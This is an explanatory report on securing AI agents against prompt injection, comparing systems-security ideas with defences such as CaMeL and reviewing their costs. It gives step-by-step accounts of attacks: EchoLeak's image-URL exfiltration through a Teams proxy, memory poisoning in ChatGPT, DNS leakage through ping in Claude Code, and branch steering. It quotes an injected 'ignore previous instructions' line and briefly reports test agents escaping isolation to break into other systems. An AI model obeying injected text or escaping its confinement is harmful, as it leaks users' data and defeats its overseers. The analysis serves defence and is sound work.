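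Processors had a similar problem, because a program's code and data are both stored as numbers in the same memory. In a classic buffer overflow, a program reserves room for a 64-character name and copies in the input without checking its length. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address where the processor should resume when the current routine ends. An attacker can send machine code followed by an address that points to it, and the processor will run that code.

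Operating systems now mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, and the processor enforces the marks. An attacker's input has to land in writable memory, so the processor won't run it. This reliably blocks the simplest attack on memory, but as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, attackers got around it by chaining together pieces of code already in the program.

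In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on a language model to keep instructions and data apart is like using the same protection with a processor that obeys the mark only most of the time. An attacker would keep trying until the processor ignored the mark.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, warns security professionals against treating the two as the same problem. David C, a technical director at the centre, wrote it after noticing that many people with web security experience did so.

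He accepts that they look alike. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a language model to score a CV against the job requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model does so, the candidate's data has become an instruction, as Anna's did.

Programmers can mitigate SQL injection with parameterised queries because databases already treat instructions and data as different kinds of thing. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. The recruiter's instruction and the hidden line both affect that prediction, and no step in the computation checks which of them has authority. David C concludes that it's "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the same way.

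Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that he considered the current defences "doomed to failure". The post is milder, describing the defences as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and recommending some of them as ways to make attacks harder.

Language models translate and do arithmetic by predicting the next token, and often do both reliably, so this method doesn't show that a model cannot learn to tell instructions from data. But nothing in the method guarantees that it will, whereas the order in which a database handles a parameterised query does guarantee that the two stay separate.

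### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, to a kind of flaw known in computer security since the time-sharing era. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers gave the compiler that customers used permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics in a file. The compiler also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output.

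The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for his debugging output. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to keep them apart. His team first added a command that let a program choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. He preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and each customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot give one to the compiler.

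The email assistant is also a deputy that can act for two parties. It has the employee's credentials, and strangers whose text it reads can get it to use them. Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in separate parts of its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a language model produces every tool call from one computation over the whole text, and nobody can reliably trace a given call to the employee or to the landlord. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

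He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the damage with ordinary software. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their text and may reveal themselves in the process. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice.

### Teaching a model the difference

Developers have tried three main ways to make models keep instructions and data apart. One is to mark the data. Microsoft (2025) describes its own technique, Spotlighting, which has three versions:

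- Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between every two words.
- Encoding converts the text into a scheme such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and symbols that the model can decode.

In each version, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Encoding distinguishes the outside text most clearly, but the model has to be good enough to decode it. The model also still has to read the attacker's words to summarise them. Microsoft says system prompts and Spotlighting lower the chance of a successful injection but don't rule it out.

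Priority training goes further by changing the weights. The developer ranks the sources of text, typically with the developer's instructions first, the user's requests second and tool results last. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source. OpenAI researchers published the first such method, which had three levels, in 2024 and tested it on GPT-3.5.

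*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises the model more heavily for more serious violations, on the grounds that a tool result overriding a platform's safety rules is worse than a conflict lower in the ranking. The paper likens its ranking to an old rule from military computer security, under which a low-ranked program may not write to high-ranked files. Unlike an operating system, which enforces that rule on every write, a trained model only tends to follow its ranking. Work on the approach continues with *IH-Challenge* (2026), which offers training data for the newest models, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), which examines how the ranking fails in models that reason before they answer.

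The third way is detection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, checks text before it reaches the main model. TaskTracker, also from Microsoft, looks for signs of injection in the main model's internal calculations instead of in the text. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

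Even with better training, detectors may also be unable to tell some injections from ordinary requests. "Please send me last month's figures" is a normal sentence in an email to a colleague. It becomes an injection only if the assistant acts on it without the employee's approval, which a detector can't predict from the wording.

In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat all three kinds of defence most of the time, though newer models may do better.

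Other research measures how well models keep instructions and data apart. One method puts the same short command first among the instructions and then in the data, and counts how often the model obeys it only in the first position. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a score for this and applied it to nine leading models of the time, none of which kept the two apart reliably. It also tested better prompts, automatically optimised prompts and further training, but none of these produced a model that was both reliable and still useful. The test has to include usefulness because a model that ignores everything would never obey a command in the data.

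*ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, but ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so every word in the email enters the model in a different form than it would in the request. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its main training, and the resulting models scored better on separating instructions from data, even without special safety training.

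ASIDE is closer to the marks on memory than the other methods are, because ordinary software decides which tokens to rotate and an attacker cannot undo that through the wording of an email. But the processor also will not run anything marked as data, whereas a model using ASIDE has to learn how to respond to the mark.

### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mail, files and chats, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security reported to Microsoft an attack on Copilot that they called EchoLeak. Like the stranger in the email assistant's threat model, the attacker could send an employee an email but could not use Copilot himself. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*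 (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

In its statement when the flaw became public, Microsoft did not say which change blocked which step of the attack. Most of the fixes below, some of them only proposed, come from *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which is based on public material and does not reproduce the attack.

1. The email had to get past a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Ravia's team worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. This was a model weakness, because the classifier is itself a trained model. Reddy and Gujral recommend continually updating such detectors, which helps until someone finds a new wording.

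2. Copilot had to select the email as relevant to the employee's question. The team therefore sent one long email with sections on many workplace topics, each repeating the instructions. This exploited an ordinary weakness in access control, since Copilot put a stranger's mail next to internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside mail in some contexts.

3. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its input and wrote it into a web address in its answer. This was the prompt injection itself, a model weakness for which no complete fix is known.

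4. Copilot's software removed links to outside websites from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. This was an ordinary web weakness, an incomplete filter. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun removing links of this kind, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content.

5. A link is harmless until someone clicks it, so the team had the model produce an image instead. Browsers load images automatically, and the request includes the full address, here with the stolen information inside it. This is an ordinary web weakness, which developers usually control with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load things. Copilot had such a policy, and it blocked the attacker's server.

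6. The policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The employee's browser contacted Teams, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen information. Web engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery. Reddy and Gujral suggest a service that fetches only addresses carrying a valid signature.

7. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had no sign of where the answer had gone wrong. This was a model weakness with a conventional remedy, because the software knows which messages it retrieved and can list them without asking the model.

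In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss says Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. The public record for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

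The discoverers gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but the Q&A on Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside email. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped the attack at the second step, but employees could no longer have asked Copilot about mail from customers or suppliers.

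Four of the seven steps relied on ordinary weaknesses. Fixing any one of the last three weaknesses (the link filter, the automatic image or the Teams service) would have kept the data from leaving without a click. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view in their purely theoretical comparison of defences. They expect strict lists of permitted addresses to stop the automatic leak, but they don't expect marking outside text to stop it. Willison (2025), a programmer who named prompt injection, wrote that the same attack had already appeared in a dozen products. It works wherever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send information out.

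Fixing the web weaknesses leaves the model as easy to fool as before, so the next attacker only has to find a new way to get data out. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack on Copilot, which Microsoft has since patched. The employee had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which passed the attacker's instructions to Copilot as if the employee had typed them. Copilot's software neutralised images only in finished answers, and the browser loaded an image while the answer was still appearing. The request for the image went through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of permitted sites and would fetch an address supplied by the attacker.

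In some products, stolen data can leave without a browser request that could be blocked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on a ChatGPT research tool connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the tool to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

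### Impossible in principle, or only unsolved?

Nobody has proved that a language model cannot keep instructions and data apart. David C says only that there may never be a full solution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists two open questions, namely what exactly separation should mean and whether anyone could build a useful model that provably achieves it.

Labelling the text is easy because the tool runner can identify which tokens came from an email, and ASIDE shows how to build that label into the model's input. It is harder to make a trained model treat text according to its label, whatever the text says. Microsoft attributes the lack of guarantees partly to randomness in how models generate text. But even a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can give a harmful answer when an attacker changes the text.

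Gruss compares today's agents to a person who does everything he reads. There is some reason to hope that agents can become more careful, because people also read instructions and information in the same text, and an office worker who opens a stranger's letter doesn't usually do whatever it says. But people also fall for scams, which is why companies require a second signature on large payments, so even a model as careful as a good employee would need outside checks.

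A more basic difficulty is that users often want the agent to follow instructions it finds in data. If the employee says "send the landlord whatever he needs for the meter reading", the details of the task are in the landlord's email. An agent that connects to an unfamiliar service has to read the service's documentation and do what it says. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise a GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and decides to summarise both. The user didn't ask for the second summary, but most users would welcome it.

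Christodorescu and colleagues think that whether an instruction found in data is an attack depends on who supplied it and how far it changes the task. A request from the landlord for a meter reading is within what the employee asked for, but a request from him for her ten latest emails isn't. A rule to ignore all instructions in data would block both requests, and a rule based on the sender alone would allow both. The agent, or something supervising it, has to judge what the employee meant to permit, which she may not have thought about herself.

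Perfect separation of instructions and data would also leave other attacks possible. If a false invoice in an email gives the wrong bank account, the assistant can pass the number to the payment tool without following any instruction in the email. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they don't stop a database from storing a false address.

Separating instructions from data is still unsolved for tasks where the agent needs only information from the outside text, such as scoring a CV, though better architectures may get much closer to it. Complete separation is the wrong goal when the user gives that text some authority, because it would stop the agent from doing the job.

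Web browsers also run instructions from strangers, since almost every web page contains scripts. Browsers restrict what each script can reach according to which site it came from, without trying to judge whether it is well-meant. Agents mostly lack both a reliable record of where instructions came from and firm limits on what they can do. It is hard to tell the source of an instruction once it is in the model's input, and the limits are often only learned tendencies of the model. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is one attempt to impose firm limits from outside the model.

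## Enforcing security rules outside the model

An operating system runs untrusted programs. When a program tries to open a file, the system first checks the request against a list of permissions, so security depends little on what the program was designed to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, published in May 2026 and since revised, argues that agents should work the same way, with the language model free to request any action and ordinary software controlling which ones are carried out.

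### Checking actions instead of text

In the email assistant, this means taking the model out of the trusted computing base and making the tool runner the reference monitor. Even if a stranger's email fools the model completely and the model asks to forward the mailbox, on this view there is no security violation if the tool runner refuses, because the forbidden action never took place. The same holds whether the bad request came from an attacker, a mistake by the model, or a goal that the model picked up in training against its developers' wishes.

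Security checks belong at the agent's "action boundary", the set of interfaces through which it reads or changes anything protected, including files, commands, network connections and anything it saves for later sessions. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads while working can widen it.

Enforcing security rules outside the model makes the system depend more on the operating system, isolation software, policy and monitor, which all remain trusted. The tool runner has to withstand deliberately malformed requests from the model, just as an operating system's kernel has to withstand hostile programs. The team also accepts the risk that the policy is wrong, even if it is perfectly enforced.

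### Eleven attacks and five principles

The team took five principles from systems security and checked eleven published attacks on agents against them.

| Principle | What it requires of an agent | Attacks that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows, even by indirect routes | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
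| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base | The agent cannot alter the parts that enforce the rules | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who approve or configure things wrongly | 2 |

The finding that all eleven attacks violated the information-flow principle is less striking than it looks. In one case, the team counted a violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. By that standard, every successful prompt injection violates the principle. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, and most of them end with stolen data.

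One of his attacks targeted ChatGPT's Mac app, which has a feature called Memories that stores facts about the user for later conversations. Injected instructions in a web page or document could make the app store the attacker's text as a memory. ChatGPT then sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server through the address of an invisible image, as in EchoLeak. But this leak continued in every later conversation, even after the user had closed the malicious page.

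The team counts this as a failure of tamper resistance because outside text changed a store that the app trusted. The team's written analysis also describes a failure of least privilege, since the app could contact any server at any time, whatever the user had asked for. The table doesn't mark this second failure. Marking it would bring the count for least privilege to seven. The text and table also disagree about an attack on Cursor, a code editor, so the counts are best read as rough judgements.

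The second attack worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands on the programmer's own machine. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then ping an address that contained them.

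Before `ping` can contact a computer by name, it has to look the name up in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The request goes to whichever server is responsible for that part of the directory. If an attacker owns `example.com`, looking up `secretkey.example.com` sends the key to the attacker's server, even if nothing answers the ping.

The list of approved commands failed because the people who wrote it had to foresee every side effect of every command on it. A rule that nothing from the settings file may appear in a command's arguments would have been more robust, because nobody would need to know how `ping` finds an address. But to enforce such a rule, the software has to track where each piece of text came from, and a language model's output doesn't include that information.

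### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tracks the origins of data by keeping it away from the model that plans. The idea started with *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools.

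Suppose the landlord has changed his email address, and the employee types "find the landlord's new email address in his last message and tell him we will pay on Friday". CaMeL's privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, and uses them to write a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program below adapts an example from Willison's (2025) *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

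```
message = get_last_email(sender="landlord")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the landlord's email address in [message]",
    output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Rent",
           body="We will pay on Friday.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line.

1. It fetches the message and attaches labels to it. One records the source, here an email from outside, and another lists who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they are tags on data, unlike the capabilities in Hardy's design, which work as keys.
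2. It passes the message to the quarantined model, which has to answer with something in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the answer under the name `address` and gives it the message's labels, because it came from the message.
3. Before sending anything, it runs the policy for `send_email`, a small function that examines the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Here the policy allows only trusted recipients. The address came from an email, so unless it is already on the employee's list of known contacts, the software asks her to approve it.

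Suppose the message also contains a line asking for her ten latest emails. The privileged model never reads that line. The line may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot call a tool, and no step in the program collects ten emails. The attacker can only get a wrong address into `address`. In Willison's original design, the reply would then have gone to the wrong person, whereas CaMeL's labels flag the address to the employee.

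The labels also help with the false invoice, where a stranger changes a bank account number without giving the model any instruction. The number carries the label of the email it came from, so a payment policy can require approval. If the program had copied a confidential document into the message, the interpreter could have compared the recipient with the document's list of permitted readers.

This design also improves privacy, because the company that supplies the privileged model sees the employee's request but none of her mail. Extracting an address is easy enough for a small model, which could run on her own computer.

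### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks that use simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tools. Testers plant attackers' instructions in the data that the tools return. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests by other groups support the security claim but show that CaMeL greatly reduces the number of tasks completed.

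In tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. These results may understate CaMeL's performance, because the testers had adapted it to their own setup and had little reason to tune a rival system.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough for a personal computer. It covers CaMeL, the paper's own CapLite system and three other defences in which the model writes a rule or plan that software then enforces.

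| Defence | What the model writes | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on tool use | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
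| CapLite | A plan, which software checks against the user's words | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped all but 20 attacks, and 17 of those 20 succeeded on a single model. But it completed well under half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and one did so in 68% of attempts. CaMeL allows up to ten rounds of repair, and these repairs used many of the tokens. CaMeL was also significantly slower than lighter defences in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

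*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents, with CaMeL around each agent. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Better models will probably not recover all of the lost usefulness, because some of the loss arises from having the privileged model write code that handles a tool's answer before seeing one. The testers had to add a description of each tool's output format for this reason. If the employee says "do whatever the landlord's email asks", no program written in advance can contain the right steps. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere openly accepted this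 trade-off. Their designs resist injection by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as one of three gaps, along with manipulated output and side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into her request, the text goes directly to the privileged model. SearchLeak, the attack on Copilot in which a link supplied the request, would have reached that model in the same way.

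The guarantee also does not extend from one agent to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information on job applicants, summarises it and sends a third agent the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary. All three agents ran CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address, which the first two agents correctly treated as data. But the third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

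Their remedy resembles a parameterised query. The coordinator sends its instruction in one field and outside values in another, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across the five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. On the professional tasks, the remedy lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 points on average.

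A third limit is that some agents have no well-defined tools. A computer-use agent looks at the screen and clicks, and the effect of a click depends on what is at that position. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model plan for every screen the agent might encounter. These plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

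An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan, but he can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, the plan may include a step that closes a cookie notice if there is one. The agent then clicks an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice and lands on the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, and found attacks that got past each check. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) leaves open how software could check for effects hidden behind an otherwise valid request.

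In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) criticize CaMeL for checking tool calls one at a time while the program is running. CaMeL therefore can't easily express a rule such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must close or escalate the ticket before finishing", and it may do hours of work before reaching a forbidden step. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches them for violations before any tool runs. If it finds one, the privileged model gets the offending path and tries to repair the program. Because the diagram simplifies loops, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

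### When every label applies to everything

Labels are useful only while they differ between pieces of data. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of this morning's three messages and wants the time of the team meeting added to the shared calendar. The first message, from the personnel department, concerns a colleague's sick leave, and only the employee and that department may read it. The second is a newsletter from a stranger, so its source is untrusted. The third, from her team leader, gives the meeting time as three o'clock, and the whole team may read it.

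A model that reads all three inputs mixes them in one computation, so the software has to assume that any part of the summary may depend on any of them and give the summary all their labels. The summary is then both confidential and untrusted, so the agent can't put "three o'clock" in the shared calendar, even though it came from a message that everyone on the team may read. Anything the agent derives from the summary inherits its labels. After a few more steps, every item carries every label and the policy blocks nearly all useful work, a problem security researchers call label explosion.

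The caution is justified because the newsletter could have contained an instruction for the model to change the time. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such labels and treats them as a safe overestimate of what untrusted data may have influenced.

CaMeL postpones the problem by keeping values separate. Its program could have the quarantined model extract the meeting time from the team leader's message alone, so the answer would carry only that message's labels. But the program's author must know in advance which message matters, and a request to summarise the morning's messages has to combine them.

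*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three lines of research. One would replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. Another would remove or alter an input and see whether the agent's action changes. The third would examine the model's internal calculations to trace which inputs an output came from. All three would probably produce estimates, and attackers look for cases where the estimates are wrong.

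Until something better exists, people have to make exceptions, and information-flow control has two established kinds. Declassification releases a specific piece of sensitive data, and endorsement lets a specific piece of untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. The employee could endorse "three o'clock" with a click, but if she has to do so thirty times a day, she'll stop reading the questions. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own design.

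### Agents as operating systems

Most agents in use have nothing as elaborate as CaMeL. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked at OpenClaw and similar agents, which people install on their own computers and connect to their files, accounts and messages. They matched the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system:

- The language model corresponds to a user whom the system doesn't trust.
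- The agent's surrounding software corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to everything else.
- Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests through which programs ask the kernel to do things.
- The text that the model is working on corresponds to memory, and files to permanent storage.

In tests of OpenClaw and three related agents, one of them built mainly for security, several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one shared sequence, much as if every program on a computer used the same memory. They also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code could also defeat the permissions.

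Many of the agents' safety rules were only sentences in a text file that the model reads, so later text can override them. OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025, had more than 100 CVE records by the time of the study. Pirch and colleagues think that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that a few abilities remain insecure by design.

Ordinary operating-system permissions are too broad for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. They usually belong to a person's account, so the email assistant can do whatever the employee can. It needs narrower permissions that depend on the task.

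Security rules also need a point where software can check them. The Android phone system can check whether an app may use the camera because "use the camera" is a single, definite request. An agent that clicks on web pages makes no such requests. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks to delete a message, the browser has to send a deletion request in a form that software can recognise. Website owners have to document what their requests mean. Programs outside the browser may have no comparable point to check.

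### Turning a request into a policy

Someone also has to write the narrower permissions. The developer of a phone app can do this once because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task can change with each request, and so can the permissions it needs.

Christodorescu and colleagues consider the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it access to nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Then the user adds "summarize issue 745 for me". The software could clear the agent's working text and derive a new policy from scratch, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. Or it could extend the old policy while the working text contains comments by strangers, who may have written them to influence the extension. Nobody has a secure general method for extending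 a policy under these conditions.

Other requests are vague. If the employee says "tell everyone affected that the payment will be late, but don't share anything sensitive", a policy needs an exact list of the people affected and an exact test for what is sensitive. Both depend on facts about her company that she didn't mention.

Ideally, her sentence and the formal policy would give the same verdict on every action in every situation the agent could reach. The team behind the position paper explains why nobody can check this directly. A sentence in ordinary language can have several meanings, so any automatic comparison is itself a guess. The team breaks the problem into three parts:

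- Someone has to define the terms a request relies on, such as "sensitive" or "trusted site".
- Researchers have to find restricted forms of request and policy that make the comparison dependable.
- A translator has to come with a limit on how far its policy can stray from the request, and must be able to update the policy as the task develops.

Having a language model write the policy returns the model to the trusted computing base. A comparison by Xu and colleagues included Progent, which asks the model for a policy and then enforces it strictly. Attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models, and the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, so the policies were both too loose and too strict. Within one family of models, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest. The larger models were also easier to inject when undefended, and their policies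 did not make up for it. Large commercial models may well write better policies, but the study didn't include them.

CapLite uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to set permission rules. The software sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, using the verbs in their names and descriptions. The model commits to a list of changes before it reads any outside text. The software then allows a change only if every value that determines whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request.

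This gives a firm guarantee because it requires so little interpretation, but it also makes the agent less useful. The landlord's new address appears only in his email, so CapLite would have to ask the employee about it, and in the tests such questions counted as failures. CapLite also doesn't restrict the text of a message, so a planted line could still change what the agent writes to a permitted recipient.

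*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a design that combines a learned component with a fixed-rule firewall. The learned component decides how much personal data each task may use, and adjusts its decisions based on how well tasks succeed and how much data they expose. The firewall checks all traffic with outside services, which limits the damage if the learned component misjudges what a task such as booking travel needs. This seems sensible for now, although the firewall can only enforce rules that someone has managed to write down exactly.

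### Would a robust model be enough?

If developers could train a model that reliably ignores injected instructions, enforcing security rules outside it would be a burdensome precaution. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues give this objection some support. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 against GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 might see little reason to complete fewer tasks in order to block attacks that already fail.

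Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as general robustness. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and large tests with adaptive attacks have found ways into every frontier model tested. The position paper also argues that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that decides what the user authorised will sometimes decide wrongly even when nobody is attacking it. It adds that a model's behaviour can change with small differences in the input, while a reference monitor applies the same rule each time. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't guarantee security, because attackers can design one text that gets past both.

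These replies justify some enforcement outside the model, but they don't show that every agent needs CaMeL. Little is at stake when an assistant only summarises public web pages, and a robust model may be enough protection. If an assistant makes payments, a program can check each recipient against a list of known accounts with very little overhead and without depending on the model. The decision is hardest for agents with broad access and open-ended tasks, for which strict designs reduce usefulness the most.

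### Can software contain a very capable model?

The opposite objection is that enforcement outside the model will stop working as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The team replies that failures like this come from enclosures that applied the principles incompletely, and do not prove containment impossible. It lists three advantages of explicit rules. People can explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it. They can check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, instead of relying only on tests against known attacks. They can also tighten a policy without undoing earlier protections, whereas retraining a model to fix one failure may cause another.

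The third advantage assumes that the enforcing software has no flaws, which the objection disputes. A better answer is Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep the protective part small. The email assistant's tool runner accepts a handful of requests, each with a few arguments of known types, so a capable model has much less to attack than in an environment where it can write and run programs and use large shared services. Defenders can also use capable models to look for flaws in a small monitor before they install it. The objection remains strong for agents that need a general-purpose computer, because the trusted computing base includes far more software than anyone can examine thoroughly.

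## What a trained model reveals about its training data

When the email assistant tries to retrieve a message, the tool runner can check whose mailbox it is in. The vendor has no comparable check for the mail it used to train its model further. Each message slightly changed the model's weights, and every answer to every customer depends on all of the weights. A customer who asks the assistant to finish a sentence isn't requesting anyone's record, so there is no owner or permission to check.

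The vendor may have encrypted the mail database, limited it to two engineers and logged every access. These measures protect the database, but *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, points out that attackers can also infer confidential training data from a model's predictions.

### Memorisation and extraction

The chance that a language model produces a passage word for word is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token. A ten-token passage appears in about 35% of attempts if each token has a probability of 0.9, and about once in ten billion attempts if each has a probability of 0.1.

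Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, consider a training passage memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. A model can therefore memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

Deciding what counts as "unusually high" requires a baseline, because a capable model can also produce text that was not in its training data. One earlier test counted a passage as extracted if an optimised prompt, shorter than the passage, made the model produce it. A famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed this test on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after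 Meta trained it.

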